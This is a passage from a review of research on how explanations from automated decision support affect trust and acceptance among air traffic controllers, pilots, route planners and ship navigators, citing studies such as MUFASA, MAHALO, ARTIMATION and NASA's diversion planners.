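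This can happen with the van. If R's deadline is 9:30, "immediately after P" and "at some point after P" both give a shortest round of 24 km, so checking the distance would not reveal that the model had turned the question into the wrong constraint. The software would be safer if it showed the driver the constraint in plain words and the resulting order of stops before giving its answer.

Newer language models probably misread fewer questions than those in the earlier studies. But drivers may not notice the remaining errors, because a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one and they have no list of correct answers to check it against. A company could reduce the risk by having separate software check every time and distance in the text against the solver's output. The company would also need to check the stated reason, since the same correct numbers can appear with either "R would be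 late" or "Q would be late".

### What aviation and rail guidance asks for

In its guidance on AI, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results. As Fennedy and colleagues quote it, the definition also requires an appropriate level of detail and appropriate timing. EASA separates operational explainability, for users such as controllers, from development explainability, for designers and auditors.

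Timing matters as much as content for operators. The van driver has to choose between Q and R when leaving P at 9:07, so even a perfect explanation is no help if it comes at 9:15. An auditor who wants to know why vans keep arriving late at R can wait a week but will want far more detail.

Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, review the rules for railways from the company's point of view in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, imposes strict transparency, traceability and human oversight requirements on high-risk systems, including AI in safety functions or critical infrastructure. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues expect many railway applications to be classed as high-risk. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 describes explainability as expressing the important factors behind a result in a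 way that people can understand.

None of this specifies what a signaller should see when software recommends holding a train. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues say that railways currently keep AI out of safety-critical systems, and conclude that the laws and standards don't yet give clear guidelines for using it there.

Explanation can't make up for unreliability, because knowing why a model made a mistake doesn't make the next one less likely. At the strictest level of railway safety, which applies to interlockings, a function must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues point out that AI models are typically designed to be right 80–99% of the time. The standard is less daunting for a planner like ARS, because an interlocking blocks its unsafe requests.

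Lefebvre Renard and colleagues also warn that many explanations of machine-learning models only approximate how the model reached its result. Methods that divide a prediction among its inputs can mislead when those inputs tend to change together. Gusts and thunderstorms often arrive together, so a chart explaining a fuel recommendation could attribute the extra fuel to either. For safety work, they recommend models simple enough for engineers to understand directly.

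Solving the problem again avoids this difficulty because the answer comes from the planner's own rules and inputs. With an exact solver, "R would be reached at 9:22" follows correctly from those rules and inputs, although the driver may know that some of them are wrong.

Designers have little research on control rooms to fill the gaps in the rules. *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* (Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, 2025) examined 25 studies from the previous decade on explainability, trust or operators' situational awareness. Seven covered explainability. Two concerned railways, and only one of those looked at explanations.

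## Do explanations make air traffic controllers accept automated advice?

In several experiments, air traffic controllers received automated advice with different amounts of explanation. So far, more explanation has not reliably led controllers to accept more advice, and it may sometimes lead them to accept less. They have generally been more likely to accept advice that resembles their own solutions, although they sometimes reject even that.

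### Finding a safe turn

Controllers who handle aircraft between airports must keep them at least five nautical miles (about nine kilometres) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two aircraft are in conflict if they will come closer than that on their present courses. The controller can resolve the conflict by turning one of them, changing its speed or moving it to another altitude.

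Suppose two aircraft are flying at the same altitude and the same speed of 480 knots, one heading east and the other north. Each is 40 nautical miles from the point where their paths cross, so they will get there together in five minutes. If the eastbound aircraft turns right by θ degrees now and holds its new heading, the smallest distance between the two will be:

closest approach = 56.6 × sin(θ/2) miles

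Here 56.6 is the distance between the two aircraft at the start. A turn of 10 degrees gives 4.9 miles, just short of the minimum. A turn of 15 degrees gives 7.4 miles, and 20 degrees gives 9.8. Turning left by the same amount gives the same separation, but the eastbound aircraft passes in front of the northbound one instead of behind it. The controller could also turn the northbound aircraft. Many of these solutions are legal, so the choice depends partly on habit and on how much margin the controller likes to leave.

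The solution space diagram, developed at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), shows these options. When the controller selects an aircraft, the diagram appears around it. Direction represents heading, and distance from the centre represents speed. Coloured areas mark the combinations of heading and speed that would cause a conflict.

The software works out these areas from relative motion. Let *v* be the velocity of the selected aircraft, *w* the velocity of another aircraft and *d* the distance between them. The two will pass within five miles of each other if *v* − *w* points to within this angle of the other aircraft:

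arcsin(5 ÷ *d*)

The velocities that meet this condition form a triangle with its tip at *w*. The angle is 5 degrees at 56.6 miles and 14 degrees at 20 miles, so the unsafe area widens as the aircraft approach each other. The software draws a triangle for each nearby aircraft, and any heading and speed outside all the triangles is safe.

When software recommends a turn, the controller can use the diagram to check that the turn is safe and see what else would work. But the diagram doesn't show why the software chose one safe turn over another.

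### Controllers who received their own solutions

A controller who rejects an advisory may dislike taking advice from a machine or may prefer a different solution. The European research project MUFASA tried to separate these reasons by giving controllers advice identical to their own solutions. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes how the researchers did this without conflict-solving software.

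Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first solved conflicts by hand in a simulator. Each two-minute scenario contained one conflict that the researchers had designed. They rotated the map and renamed the exit points so that they could repeat the conflict without the controllers recognising it.

In the last week of the four-week study, the controllers faced these conflicts again with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of the advisories replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half came from a colleague who had solved the same conflict safely but differently. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory. They later said they had not recognised their own solutions.

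| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's different solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories accepted | 192 of 256 (75.0%) | 145 of 256 (56.6%) |
| Average time to respond | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

Strategic conformance, which means matching the advice to the controller's own way of resolving conflicts, raised acceptance by 18 percentage points, even though the researchers had not explained the advice any better. The matching advice was not necessarily better either, since the non-matching advice also resolved the conflict. Westin warns that people can come to accept and trust personalised systems regardless of how well those systems perform.

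Controllers also accepted more advisories in heavy traffic (74.6%) than in light traffic (57.0%). Westin suggests that they may not have fully evaluated the advice under time pressure. If so, they accepted some advisories because they lacked the time to object.

The most surprising result was that controllers rejected a quarter of their own solutions, 64 of 256 by Westin's count. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a web page about the follow-up project, gives 61 (23.8%), but only Westin's figure fits the total of 337 accepted advisories. The researchers may have encouraged some rejections by telling controllers that each advisory would solve the conflict, but not necessarily in the best way, and by inviting them to look for solutions they preferred.

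### Why reject your own solution?

*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) tested three possible reasons why controllers reject automated advice: they might be inconsistent, they might be biased against machines, or the display might not have shown them enough. Fourteen Swedish controllers took part, five experienced and nine in training.

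To measure consistency, the researchers had all 14 controllers solve the same right-angle conflict by hand four times. Seven consistently turned one aircraft to pass behind the other, four consistently turned one to pass in front, and three did each twice. But only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. Controllers therefore tended to have a general style but varied in how they carried it out.

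Controllers' stated preferences didn't always match the solutions they produced. Seven controllers consistently sent aircraft A behind aircraft B, yet nobody named this as their preferred solution in the questionnaire. Four said they would rather send B behind A.

A moderate amount of inconsistency could account for all the rejected replays. Suppose a conflict has two sensible solutions and a controller chooses the usual one 76% of the time. The chance that an earlier choice matches today's is:

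0.76² + 0.24² = 0.635

A replay would then differ from what the controller wants today 36.5% of the time. If controllers accept every advisory that matches today's choice and reject 68% of the rest, they will reject 25% of replays (0.365 × 0.68) and 43% of advisories that propose the opposite of their earlier solution (0.635 × 0.68). Both figures match MUFASA's results. Controllers' inconsistency could therefore explain those results by itself, though the match doesn't prove that it does.

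The evidence on bias against machines is weaker. The five experienced controllers received advisories attributed either to another controller or to automation. They accepted 19 of 20, leaving almost no variation to explain. On sliding scales, they rated the "human" solutions as somewhat safer and more like their own, even though the solutions were identical. Two participants also reported accepting advisories they disagreed with, so acceptance doesn't necessarily indicate trust.

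The nine trainees used two versions of the solution space diagram to test whether a richer display would help. One showed only the headings that were safe at the aircraft's current speed, as in MUFASA, while the other showed the full triangles for every speed. Trainees said the fuller version was more cluttered but made the reasoning behind a solution much easier to understand. But they accepted 26 of 36 advisories overall, and acceptance did not differ between the displays.

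With the fuller diagram, the trainees felt that they understood more, but they did not accept more of the automated adviser's suggestions. The test was small, however, and both diagrams explained the traffic rather than the adviser's choice. Westin and colleagues point out that the fuller diagram didn't necessarily show why the adviser suggested one solution instead of another.

### MAHALO's three models and three displays

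A later European project, MAHALO, varied both how closely the advice matched controllers' preferences and how much the display explained. Westin, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, report simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. They excluded two because of faulty data, leaving 18 from Italy and 14 from Sweden. These controllers were much more experienced than MUFASA's, averaging 21 years in the job in Italy and 17 in Sweden.

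Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, meeting six scenarios six times each. The researchers then prepared three kinds of advice:

- Personal advisories imitated the individual controller's solutions.
- Group advisories came from a neural network that had learned from many controllers' solutions.
- Optimised advisories ignored controllers' preferences and aimed to keep aircraft separated with as little deviation from their routes as possible.

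Four to six weeks later, the controllers returned to supervise an automated agent. The least transparent display showed the recommended heading as a line. The middle one added the solution space diagram, and the most transparent one also included a short text describing the solution and its target separation.

Each controller tried all nine combinations of model and display in two scenarios, making 18 runs. Aircraft converged at an angle of 68 degrees in scenario A and 134 degrees in scenario B. Controllers could accept the advisory, adjust its heading slightly, turn the aircraft the other way or change the aircraft's altitude. The Swedish controllers could also reject the advisory outright.

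The researchers recorded these responses, how long controllers took and how far they changed the separation. Controllers also rated how much they agreed with the advice, how similar it was to their own solution, how well they understood it and how heavy their workload was.

Transparency had no significant overall effect on any of these measures. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, controllers tended to respond less favourably when the display gave more explanation.

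In the Italian scenario B, as transparency increased, agreement rose for group advisories but fell for personal and optimised ones (*p* = 0.011 for the interaction). This is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers could run 16 such tests (four measures in each country's two scenarios), and chance alone would produce about one significant result.

The match between advice and controller seemed to matter more, but the kind of advice that did best varied:

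| Country and scenario | Highest agreement | Separation the optimised advice aimed for |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimised | 6.6 miles |
| Italy, B | No significant overall difference | 7.7 miles |
| Sweden, A | Personal and optimised | 10.7 miles |
| Sweden, B | Personal and group | 10.5 miles |

The personal models were weak, which helps explain the uneven results. The researchers had planned to train a neural network on each controller's solutions but didn't have enough data. They instead looked for patterns in each controller's six solutions, but most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction or by how much. In the Italian scenario A, controllers rated the optimised advice as more like their own solutions than the advice based on their personal models.

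### When an explanation reveals a disagreement

Westin and colleagues found that the distance a controller liked to keep between aircraft was a more useful measure of how well the advice matched the controller's preferences. In each scenario, they split the controllers into two equal groups by how close their usual separation was to the optimised advisory's target. The group closer to the target generally responded better to the advice.

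In the Italian scenario B with the text explanation, the closer group typically left the planned separation unchanged, while the other group changed it by 2.6 miles. In the Swedish scenario B, the closer group typically changed it by 1.1 miles and the other group by 3.2 miles.

The researchers suggest that explanation lets controllers notice when they disagree with an advisory, which they might otherwise miss. In the earlier example of crossing aircraft, a controller who sees a line for a 15-degree turn may accept it without working out the exact separation. If the display also shows that the aircraft will pass 7.4 miles apart, a controller who prefers a ten-mile margin has a reason to add another five degrees. That controller has understood the explanation and, because of it, no longer accepts the advisory as given.

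In the Italian scenario A, the group whose preferences were farther from the target agreed more with the optimised advice than the closer group did when both saw only a line. With the full explanation, the closer group agreed more, although this second difference was not statistically significant. We would expect this reversal if the explanation had shown controllers how well the advice matched their preferences.

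The rest of the evidence is less clear. Seven measures, three displays and two scenarios in each country allow 84 comparisons between the groups. Eleven were significant, compared with about four expected by chance, and ten of the 11 favoured the group with closer preferences. But if the text exposed the disagreement, the groups should have differed mainly when it was present, and only slightly more of the significant differences occurred with the text (six) than with only the line (four). Each group also contained only seven or nine controllers.

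These samples were too small to rule out a modest benefit from explanation. There may also have been little room for improvement, since a conflict between two aircraft is fairly easy for an experienced controller to understand. In Sweden, most ratings of understanding for personal advisories were already five or six out of six with only the line.

The text also described the solution without comparing it with the one the controller preferred. A controller who reads that the aircraft will pass 7.4 miles apart isn't told why that is better than ten. Westin and colleagues propose that future systems explain why their solution is better than the operator's, but MAHALO did not test such a contrastive explanation.

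Margins of 7.4 and ten miles are both legal, and the larger one requires some extra flying but leaves more room for error. The researchers argue that transparency should help controllers judge whether a solution suits the situation, even if they then reject it. This resembles calibrated trust, except that controllers may disagree about which solution is good.

Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, turn MAHALO's results into design guidelines. They conclude that transparency isn't needed as long as the system is "doing the right thing", and that personalised advice with little explanation offers the greatest benefits. These are strong conclusions to draw from weak personal models and mixed results, and they risk confusing the right solution with the one the controller prefers. They also recommend, more cautiously, that software look for the best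 solution, take the controller's preferences into account where feasible and provide an explanation when the two differ.

### Explanations that controllers found harder to use

The ARTIMATION project tested explanations that showed much more of how the software searched for a solution. The software used a genetic algorithm, which starts with many possible sets of flight paths, keeps mostly the best ones, and combines and alters them over many rounds. It scored each set on how long any conflicts lasted, how far the aircraft flew and how many instructions the controller would have to give.

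Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2022), in *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm*, compared three ways of presenting the algorithm's solution. The "black box" showed only the recommended paths and instructions. A heat map added green and red areas based on the safe and unsafe paths the algorithm had explored. A storyboard showed the solution step by step, sometimes with a less efficient alternative, and indicated what the controller would have to do after waiting as long as possible.

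Nine experts with more than ten years' experience rated the displays from 1 to 5:

| Average rating | Black box | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood why the software chose the solution, easy conflicts | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| Understood why the software chose the solution, hard conflicts | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| Felt confident using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| Would like to use it in future | 3.22 | 2.33 | 2.78 |
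| Liked the interface | 3.78 | 2.67 | 2.22 |

Eight of the nine experts preferred the black box. The explanations did not make the experts feel they understood the software's reasons any better, even for hard conflicts. Confidence, which Hurter and colleagues used as their measure of trust, was slightly higher with explanations, but the experts were less keen to use those versions. The difference in confidence between the black box and the heat map amounts to only three rating points in total across all nine experts.

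The experts objected mainly to the time it would take to read the explanations. One said that a controller has one second to understand a proposal. Participants looked at each display for 30 to 60 seconds before drawing their own solution, according to a longer report on the project, *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024). MUFASA's controllers usually responded in five or six seconds, so ARTIMATION's explanations might be even less welcome in real traffic.

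Poor design may also have lowered the experts' ratings. The heat map covered flight paths with coloured shapes and used red, which controllers associate with a need for immediate action. The ratings therefore don't show that the experts would dislike every explanation. Hurter and colleagues recommend using detailed explanations in training, then giving controllers a simple display at work with the option to see more.

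One controller was reluctant to accept a solution that wasn't his own because he might not be able to recover quickly if something went wrong. After accepting an advisory, a controller must still make sure the aircraft pass safely, and other traffic may get in the way. Advice that follows a controller's own way of working may be easier to supervise, which is a good reason to prefer it even when another solution is slightly more efficient.

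### Newer studies with controllers

A more recent paper, *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, 2026), reached a more favourable conclusion about explanations. Its experiment compared a heat map with a black box among expert and student controllers. The heat map significantly reduced mental workload and made both groups more willing to adopt the system. The study measured workload partly through electrical activity in the brain, so it did not rely only on controllers' reports.

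This is hard to reconcile with the nine experts' preference for the black box. A controller who is willing to adopt a system may still reject a particular advisory, and might welcome a heat map because it makes bad advice easier to spot. Cartocci's result is a good reason not to dismiss visual explanations, but it doesn't show that they make controllers follow more advice.

Other recent work focuses on what controllers want. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié and Kebir, 2026) reports workshops with expert controllers about which tasks to delegate, when control should change hands and how selective explanations should be. It proposes an interface that gives brief reasons a controller can act on. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026), a study of UK controllers,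 leaves the effect of transparency techniques to future research.

### Which explanations people open

In TU Delft research on drone traffic, participants could choose what information to see while they worked, so the researchers could observe which explanations people used and also ask which they liked.

*Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management* (Zou, 2025) describes an experiment in which 16 university staff and students supervised simulated delivery drones around Rotterdam The Hague Airport. The participants were drone experts or drone traffic management researchers, not air traffic controllers. An automated planner rerouted the drones to keep them at least one kilometre from crewed aircraft, but participants could take control of any drone.

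Some of the eight buttons showed information about the situation, such as the wind or how close a drone would come to another aircraft. Others showed what the planning algorithm had done, including the areas it had searched and a step-by-step replay of the search. Each participant completed eight five-minute runs. In half of these, the planner failed to find a safe route for one of the drones.

Participants relied most on the prediction of how close a drone would come to crewed aircraft on its current route. They used the replay of the search in only eight of 128 runs (6.25%). When the planner failed, they spent much longer looking at the areas it had searched and at how far the drone's remaining battery would let it travel.

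In a survey reported in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency* (Zou and Borst, 2026), controllers and drone experts said that during normal operations they generally preferred information about the traffic situation to details of the algorithm. They thought those details would be more valuable if the automation failed.

The kind of algorithm affected how useful its explanation was. One planner searched a grid outwards from the direct route. The other grew branches in random directions and, if it found a route, kept looking for a better one until it reached a set limit. Ten participants preferred the branching planner, and several of them said its failed branches suggested where a safe route might lie. Its users also reported a lower workload in the hardest of the four traffic scenarios (*p* = 0.044).

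The advantage hardly showed in the results, though. In the hardest scenario, 12 of the 16 participants found the drone a way through with the branching planner, compared with 11 using the grid planner. In the easier scenario with a failure, 15 of 16 succeeded with each planner.

These interventions were useful because the planner could not provide a route. When the planner worked normally, participants' changes did not consistently reduce delays. Some participants deliberately gave drones a wider margin, much as the controllers in MAHALO adjusted the separation between aircraft.

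All participants could see the same kinds of information, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations made them accept more of the planner's routes. It does suggest that people want different explanations at different times. In an earlier experiment, Zou found that people generally understood path-planning algorithms better when they saw more of how the algorithms worked. But when an algorithm behaved unexpectedly, extra information that didn't clearly explain why could leave people more confused.

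Similarly, when the drone planner failed, some participants didn't understand the failure until they noticed that a new aircraft had entered the area, even though a message in the corner of the screen had announced it. Zou suggests highlighting such changes on the map, where people are already looking.

Other operators repeatedly took control of the drone and handed it back, hoping that the planner would now find a route. Zou recommends that the system keep checking for a route and tell the operator when it finds one. Until then, operators would know that handing the drone back wouldn't help.

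## Do explanations help pilots, ship's officers and route planners trust a plan?

An air traffic controller can usually picture a solution to a conflict before the software offers one. A pilot who suddenly needs another airport may not have an answer ready, because the choice depends on the weather, the runways and the state of the aircraft. We might therefore expect explanations to help pilots more than controllers. In two NASA experiments, pilots said they trusted a diversion planner more when it explained itself, but it's less clear whether they followed more of its advice. Studies of route planning and ship navigation suggest that the effect of an explanation depends heavily on what it contains.

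### Six aircraft and not much time

NASA's Emergency Landing Planner recommends where an aircraft in trouble should land, ranking runways by the estimated overall risk of flying there, making the approach and landing. In an early simulator study, pilots generally made quicker and better decisions with it in very poor weather. But many overrode its advice, favouring long runways even when shorter ones had better weather and winds, and pilots who chose worse diversions with longer runways tended to have fatal crashes in the simulator. *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014) suggests that these pilots might have chosen differently if the display had made the risk clearer.

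NASA later built the planner into the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner (ACFP), a tool for dispatchers who would support airliners flying with smaller crews. Dao (2015) reports that pilots who tried an earlier landing recommender had asked for better explanations. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested three levels of explanation on 12 airline pilots acting as these dispatchers. All but one had more than 10,000 flight hours.

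| Level | What the pilot saw |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The recommended airport and runway, its length and distance, and the type of approach |
| Value | The same, plus the chance of landing at the first attempt (for example, 55%) |
| Logic | The same as Value, plus reasons based on the flight there, the approach and the landing |

Each pilot worked through six scenarios under time pressure, diverting six aircraft in each. For three of the six, the best available runway offered at least an 80% chance of landing at the first attempt. For the other three, the best chance was between 40% and 65%. Failing meant going around for another try, not crashing. At every level, pilots could look up the weather and approach charts and ask the planner about other airports.

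Stated trust was lowest at the baseline and highest with the reasons, a statistically significant difference. Pilots also checked less. They looked up the weather or charts behind a recommendation 62–65% of the time at the baseline, compared with 28–44% at the two higher levels. How often they investigated other airports depended on the risk:

| Pilots investigated other airports | Baseline | Value | Logic |
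|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk aircraft | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High-risk aircraft | 73% | 76% | 78% |

With the percentage on the screen, pilots searched less on the safer diversions but kept searching on the risky ones. For six aircraft, this works out at about 3.4 searches per scenario instead of 4.4. Trust was highest when pilots also saw the reasons, but the reasons made almost no further difference to how much they checked or searched.

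According to the paper's summary, pilots agreed with the planner more as transparency increased, but the effect was not significant in the paper's own test. Pilots already followed between 73% and 95% of the recommendations, depending on the condition, so there wasn't much room for an increase. For high-risk aircraft, five of the 12 pilots followed every recommendation at the baseline, six with the percentage, and only two with both the percentage and the reasons. There were too few pilots to show that the reasons reduced acceptance, but the results don't show that they increased it.

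The extra searches for high-risk aircraft were futile by the planner's own calculations, because it had already recommended the runway with the lowest risk. Sadler and colleagues suggest that pilots believed the risk figure but doubted that the planner had found the best airport. The doubt is sensible, because a display that gives a 55% chance of success at one airport doesn't show whether another offers 60%. Listing the reasons for the 55% wouldn't show whether another airport is better. A contrastive explanation would include the next-best airport's chance for comparison, but pilots had to request that figure themselves.

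The reasons may not have conveyed how the planner worked, either. In an interview afterwards, one pilot suggested that the planner make decisions in effectively the way it already did.

### When the pilot knows something the planner doesn't

In an earlier study, Ho and colleagues tested the same three levels on 12 airline pilots, using slides instead of a moving simulation and setting no time limit. Pilots rated the safety of several diversions and ranked five of them from best to worst. In half the scenarios, the pilots had relevant information that the planner lacked. For example, a passenger needed urgent medical care, but the planner did not take hospitals into account.

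Trust again rose with the level of explanation, though only the difference between the lowest and highest levels was significant. Pilots' safety ratings also moved significantly closer to the planner's. For the rankings, the researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

| Agreement between pilots' and planner's rankings | No explanation | Percentage | Percentage and reasons |
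|---|---|---|---|
| Planner had the same information | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Pilot knew more than the planner | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

When the planner had all the facts, seeing the percentage seemed to bring pilots' rankings closer to the planner's, and seeing the reasons had no further effect. When the planner lacked an important fact, agreement stayed low until pilots saw the reasons. Ho and colleagues suggest the reasons may have been too convincing, leading pilots to agree when they should have disagreed. Neither trend was statistically significant, and differences between the scenarios could explain the jump in agreement to 0.42.

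Pilots rated their trust once for each level of explanation, after two scenarios that might include either kind, so the ratings don't show whether they trusted the planner more only when it deserved it. All 12 pilots preferred to have the reasons, and one said the reasons "helped me catch something that I would have otherwise missed". The same reasons could plausibly help a pilot notice a crosswind but distract them from a sick passenger.

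A more recent experiment, reported in *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), gives clearer evidence that pilots can miss what a planner leaves out. The researchers divided 32 airline pilots among four versions of a diversion tool. In one scenario, a power cut closes Hamburg's airport about an hour before landing. The software recommends Hanover but ignores the many other flights bound for Hamburg, whose pilots will also want to land there. The researchers had told the participants that the software considered only the factors in its table, which did not include traffic.

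Of the eight pilots who had a plain table of airports, only one chose Hanover without considering the traffic. Six of the eight pilots in another group did so when their tool gave recommendations but was available only after Hamburg had closed. In a third group, whose tool gave recommendations and could also be used to look at nearby airports during normal flight, three of the eight did so. The recommendations came with yellow and red marks on any criterion that an airport barely met or failed. These marks explained the ranking, but every version with recommendations included them, so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the recommendations themselves.

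The remaining eight pilots saw coloured marks but no recommendation, and four of them made the same choice without considering the traffic. The software had used red to mark slightly wet runways at Berlin and some other airports. Pilots judged the wetness harmless, but many found the colour hard to ignore.

Pilots had more questions about the tool's inputs than about its reasoning. Seventeen of the 32 wanted to know what the figures covered, such as whether the flight time included the approach. Only three wondered why the tool had recommended a particular airport. A note beside Hanover saying that the ranking ignored other diverted flights might have helped more than reasons for choosing Hanover, although the researchers didn't test such a note.

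### Letting the operator set the priorities

*A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, by Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, describes a later version of the ACFP in which operators could direct the planner as well as read its reasons. An operator chose a "play", such as a medical emergency, which set how much weight the planner gave each factor. A table then showed these weights and how each airport did on every factor, in units such as miles instead of abstract scores.

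In one example, the planner recommended Cheyenne because its airport was three nautical miles from a trauma centre. Denver's airport was closer to the aircraft but farther from a trauma centre. An operator who thought landing quickly was more important could raise the weight on arrival time, run the planner again and see whether the recommendation changed.

Four dispatchers and two pilots each supervised up to 30 aircraft for 50 minutes with these features and 50 minutes without them. Recommendations in the simpler version still came with reasons, so this was a test of adding control and more detail, not of explanation versus no explanation.

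All six preferred the fuller version. On a nine-point scale, their confidence that they had chosen suitable airports averaged 7.8 with it and 6.3 without it, a significant difference. But their willingness to rely on a recommendation without hesitation hardly changed (5.7 versus 5.2), and they were reluctant to let the planner decide for them.

Six people are too few to rule out a real increase in reliance. The fuller version also included an electronic checklist, so we can't tell which feature raised their confidence. Being more confident in their own choices doesn't mean the operators trusted the planner more. They may have valued the ACFP as a way to test their own priorities. Confidence ratings also don't measure whether they chose better airports.

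### Accurate advice and well-explained advice

Trust might rise because the advice is good or because the explanation is persuasive. *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning* (Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman, 2022) reports an experiment that varied both. The 247 participants, recruited online and mostly without expert knowledge of routing, assigned delivery trucks to neighbouring regions on a map to earn as much revenue as possible. Short-haul trucks could cover up to two regions and long-haul trucks up to three.

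In each of four scenarios, a different software "bot" proposed a plan, which participants could change. The plans earned 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the best possible revenue. Before starting, each participant received no explanation of the bots' algorithm, a written one, a flowchart or annotated tables of example solutions.

Participants trusted the perfectly accurate bot significantly more than the least accurate one, and when they ranked the bots afterwards, the order broadly followed accuracy. But accuracy explained only 1.5% to 6.5% of the variation in trust, depending on the scenario.

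The researchers report no comparable result for explanation. They had predicted that people would trust the bots more after a detailed explanation than after a simple written one, but they report only which explanations people liked and understood. Participants saw all three explanations after finishing the task. The written one ranked first, with 40% choosing it, and also scored highest for comprehension, while the flowchart scored lowest. In their written comments, however, more people favoured the annotated tables. These results don't show whether any explanation changed trust or led to better plans.

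These explanations could hardly have helped participants judge which plans to trust, because they described how the algorithm worked in general. A participant read the same description whether the next plan was perfect or earned only 40% of the possible revenue, and had to check the plan against the figures on the map to tell which it was.

Participants also did significantly better with the perfect bot than with any of the others. Frame and colleagues think people fixated on the poor plans even when they distrusted them. That may be right, but nobody did the task without advice, so the experiment can't show whether the poor plans made people do worse or the perfect plan simply gave them the answer.

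Participants' average scores ranged from 72.5% to 76.9% across the scenarios. If these scores are on the same scale as the bots' accuracy, and the four bots were equally common, accepting every plan unchanged would have earned about 70%, so checking the plans gained participants only a few points on average. The bots' accuracy explained less than 4% of the variation in participants' scores, so participants were not simply accepting the plans. They must have improved many of the poor plans and made some of the perfect ones worse.

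People who said they were familiar with algorithms or knew about route planning trusted the bots more and performed worse. They were members of the public describing their own knowledge, and experienced truck dispatchers might do much better.

### Watching the software search

Liu, Marriott and colleagues at Monash University in Australia tested more directly whether people can tell a good route plan from a bad one. In two experiments, reported in *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction* (2022), they asked people to judge software that planned electricians' routes to customers. The software had to meet every appointment time and keep the total distance as short as possible.

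Liu, Marriott and colleagues created the different "solvers" by saving plans of different quality beforehand. The good solver's plans were the best that a real solver had found in up to 30 minutes, and the poor solver's plans were 30% worse.

In the first experiment, 28 people, mostly students and researchers, rated both solvers with and without feedback on the search. The feedback was an animation of the plans the solver had found along the way and a chart of the distance falling with each improvement. Participants said they understood both solvers better with feedback, but the feedback significantly raised their trust only in the poor one, probably because their ratings of the good solver were already high. The number of participants who trusted the poor solver more than the good one rose from five without feedback to 13 with it.

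The chart was reassuring because the line always went down, which one participant called "always a good sign". But the line goes down for any solver that records only its improvements. Suppose the best possible plan is 100 km long. A good solver might start with a plan of 150 km and finish at 100 km, while a poor one starts at 195 km and finishes at 130 km. Both lines fall by a third, but the poor solver's final plan is still 30 km too long.

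The researchers had also adjusted the charts to give the lines similar slopes, after finding in early tests that people judged a solver by how steeply its line fell. The feedback therefore gave people little information about which solver was better. A chart that also showed a proven lower bound, for example that no plan could be shorter than 98 km, would have made the poor plan's 130 km look suspicious.

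### Trying to beat the plan

In the second experiment, some participants could test a plan by changing it. Liu, Marriott and colleagues added a medium solver, whose plans were 15% worse than the good solver's, and divided 30 people into three groups of 10. One group could only look at the plans. Another could drag customers to a different place in the order or to another electrician and see how the distance changed. The third could do this and also press a button to find the best order of visits for one electrician.

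Five of the ten people who could only look at the plans trusted the medium solver more than the good one, compared with none of the ten who had the button. The group with the button trusted the good solver significantly more and the medium solver significantly less than the other group did, so interaction made trust better calibrated.

People with the button almost never improved on the good solver's plans. On average, they beat the medium solver's plans in three of the six problems, shortening them by 7.7%, and the poor solver's in five of the six, shortening them by 10.5%. The best known plans were about 13% and 23% shorter respectively, so participants removed only about half of the excess distance. But finding any shorter plan was enough for them to discover that the solver had missed something.

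Failing to improve a plan is weaker evidence that the plan is good, because the button reordered one electrician's visits and couldn't look for a better way to share customers among the electricians, so a plan might pass this test and still be poor overall. Participants also had a single, clear goal to check the plan against. A driver who also cares about parking and locked gates would find the total distance less informative.

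Participants had up to five minutes per problem, and those without experience of optimisation or vehicle routing spent significantly longer on their judgements when they could change the plans. The extra time would be reasonable for a depot manager preparing tomorrow's rounds, but not for a controller who has 15 seconds to answer an advisory.

### Explaining a ship's next turn

Designers of automatic collision-avoidance systems for ships face a similar conflict between detail and speed. If such a system proposes a turn to starboard, the ship's officer has to judge whether the turn will keep clear of every other vessel and follow the collision regulations. The doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* reports observing and interviewing 11 navigators, and developing designs with five, before building a display for this task.

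Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues then ran an experiment, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, in which 34 navigators interpreted the system's plans in 16 traffic situations. Four versions of the display showed different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening and what would happen next) without adding to their mental workload. It also offset the effect of complex traffic on how well they understood the system's reasoning. But they took longer to understand its decisions and plans when the display showed that reasoning. The experiment did not measure trust or whether the navigators would have accepted the plan.

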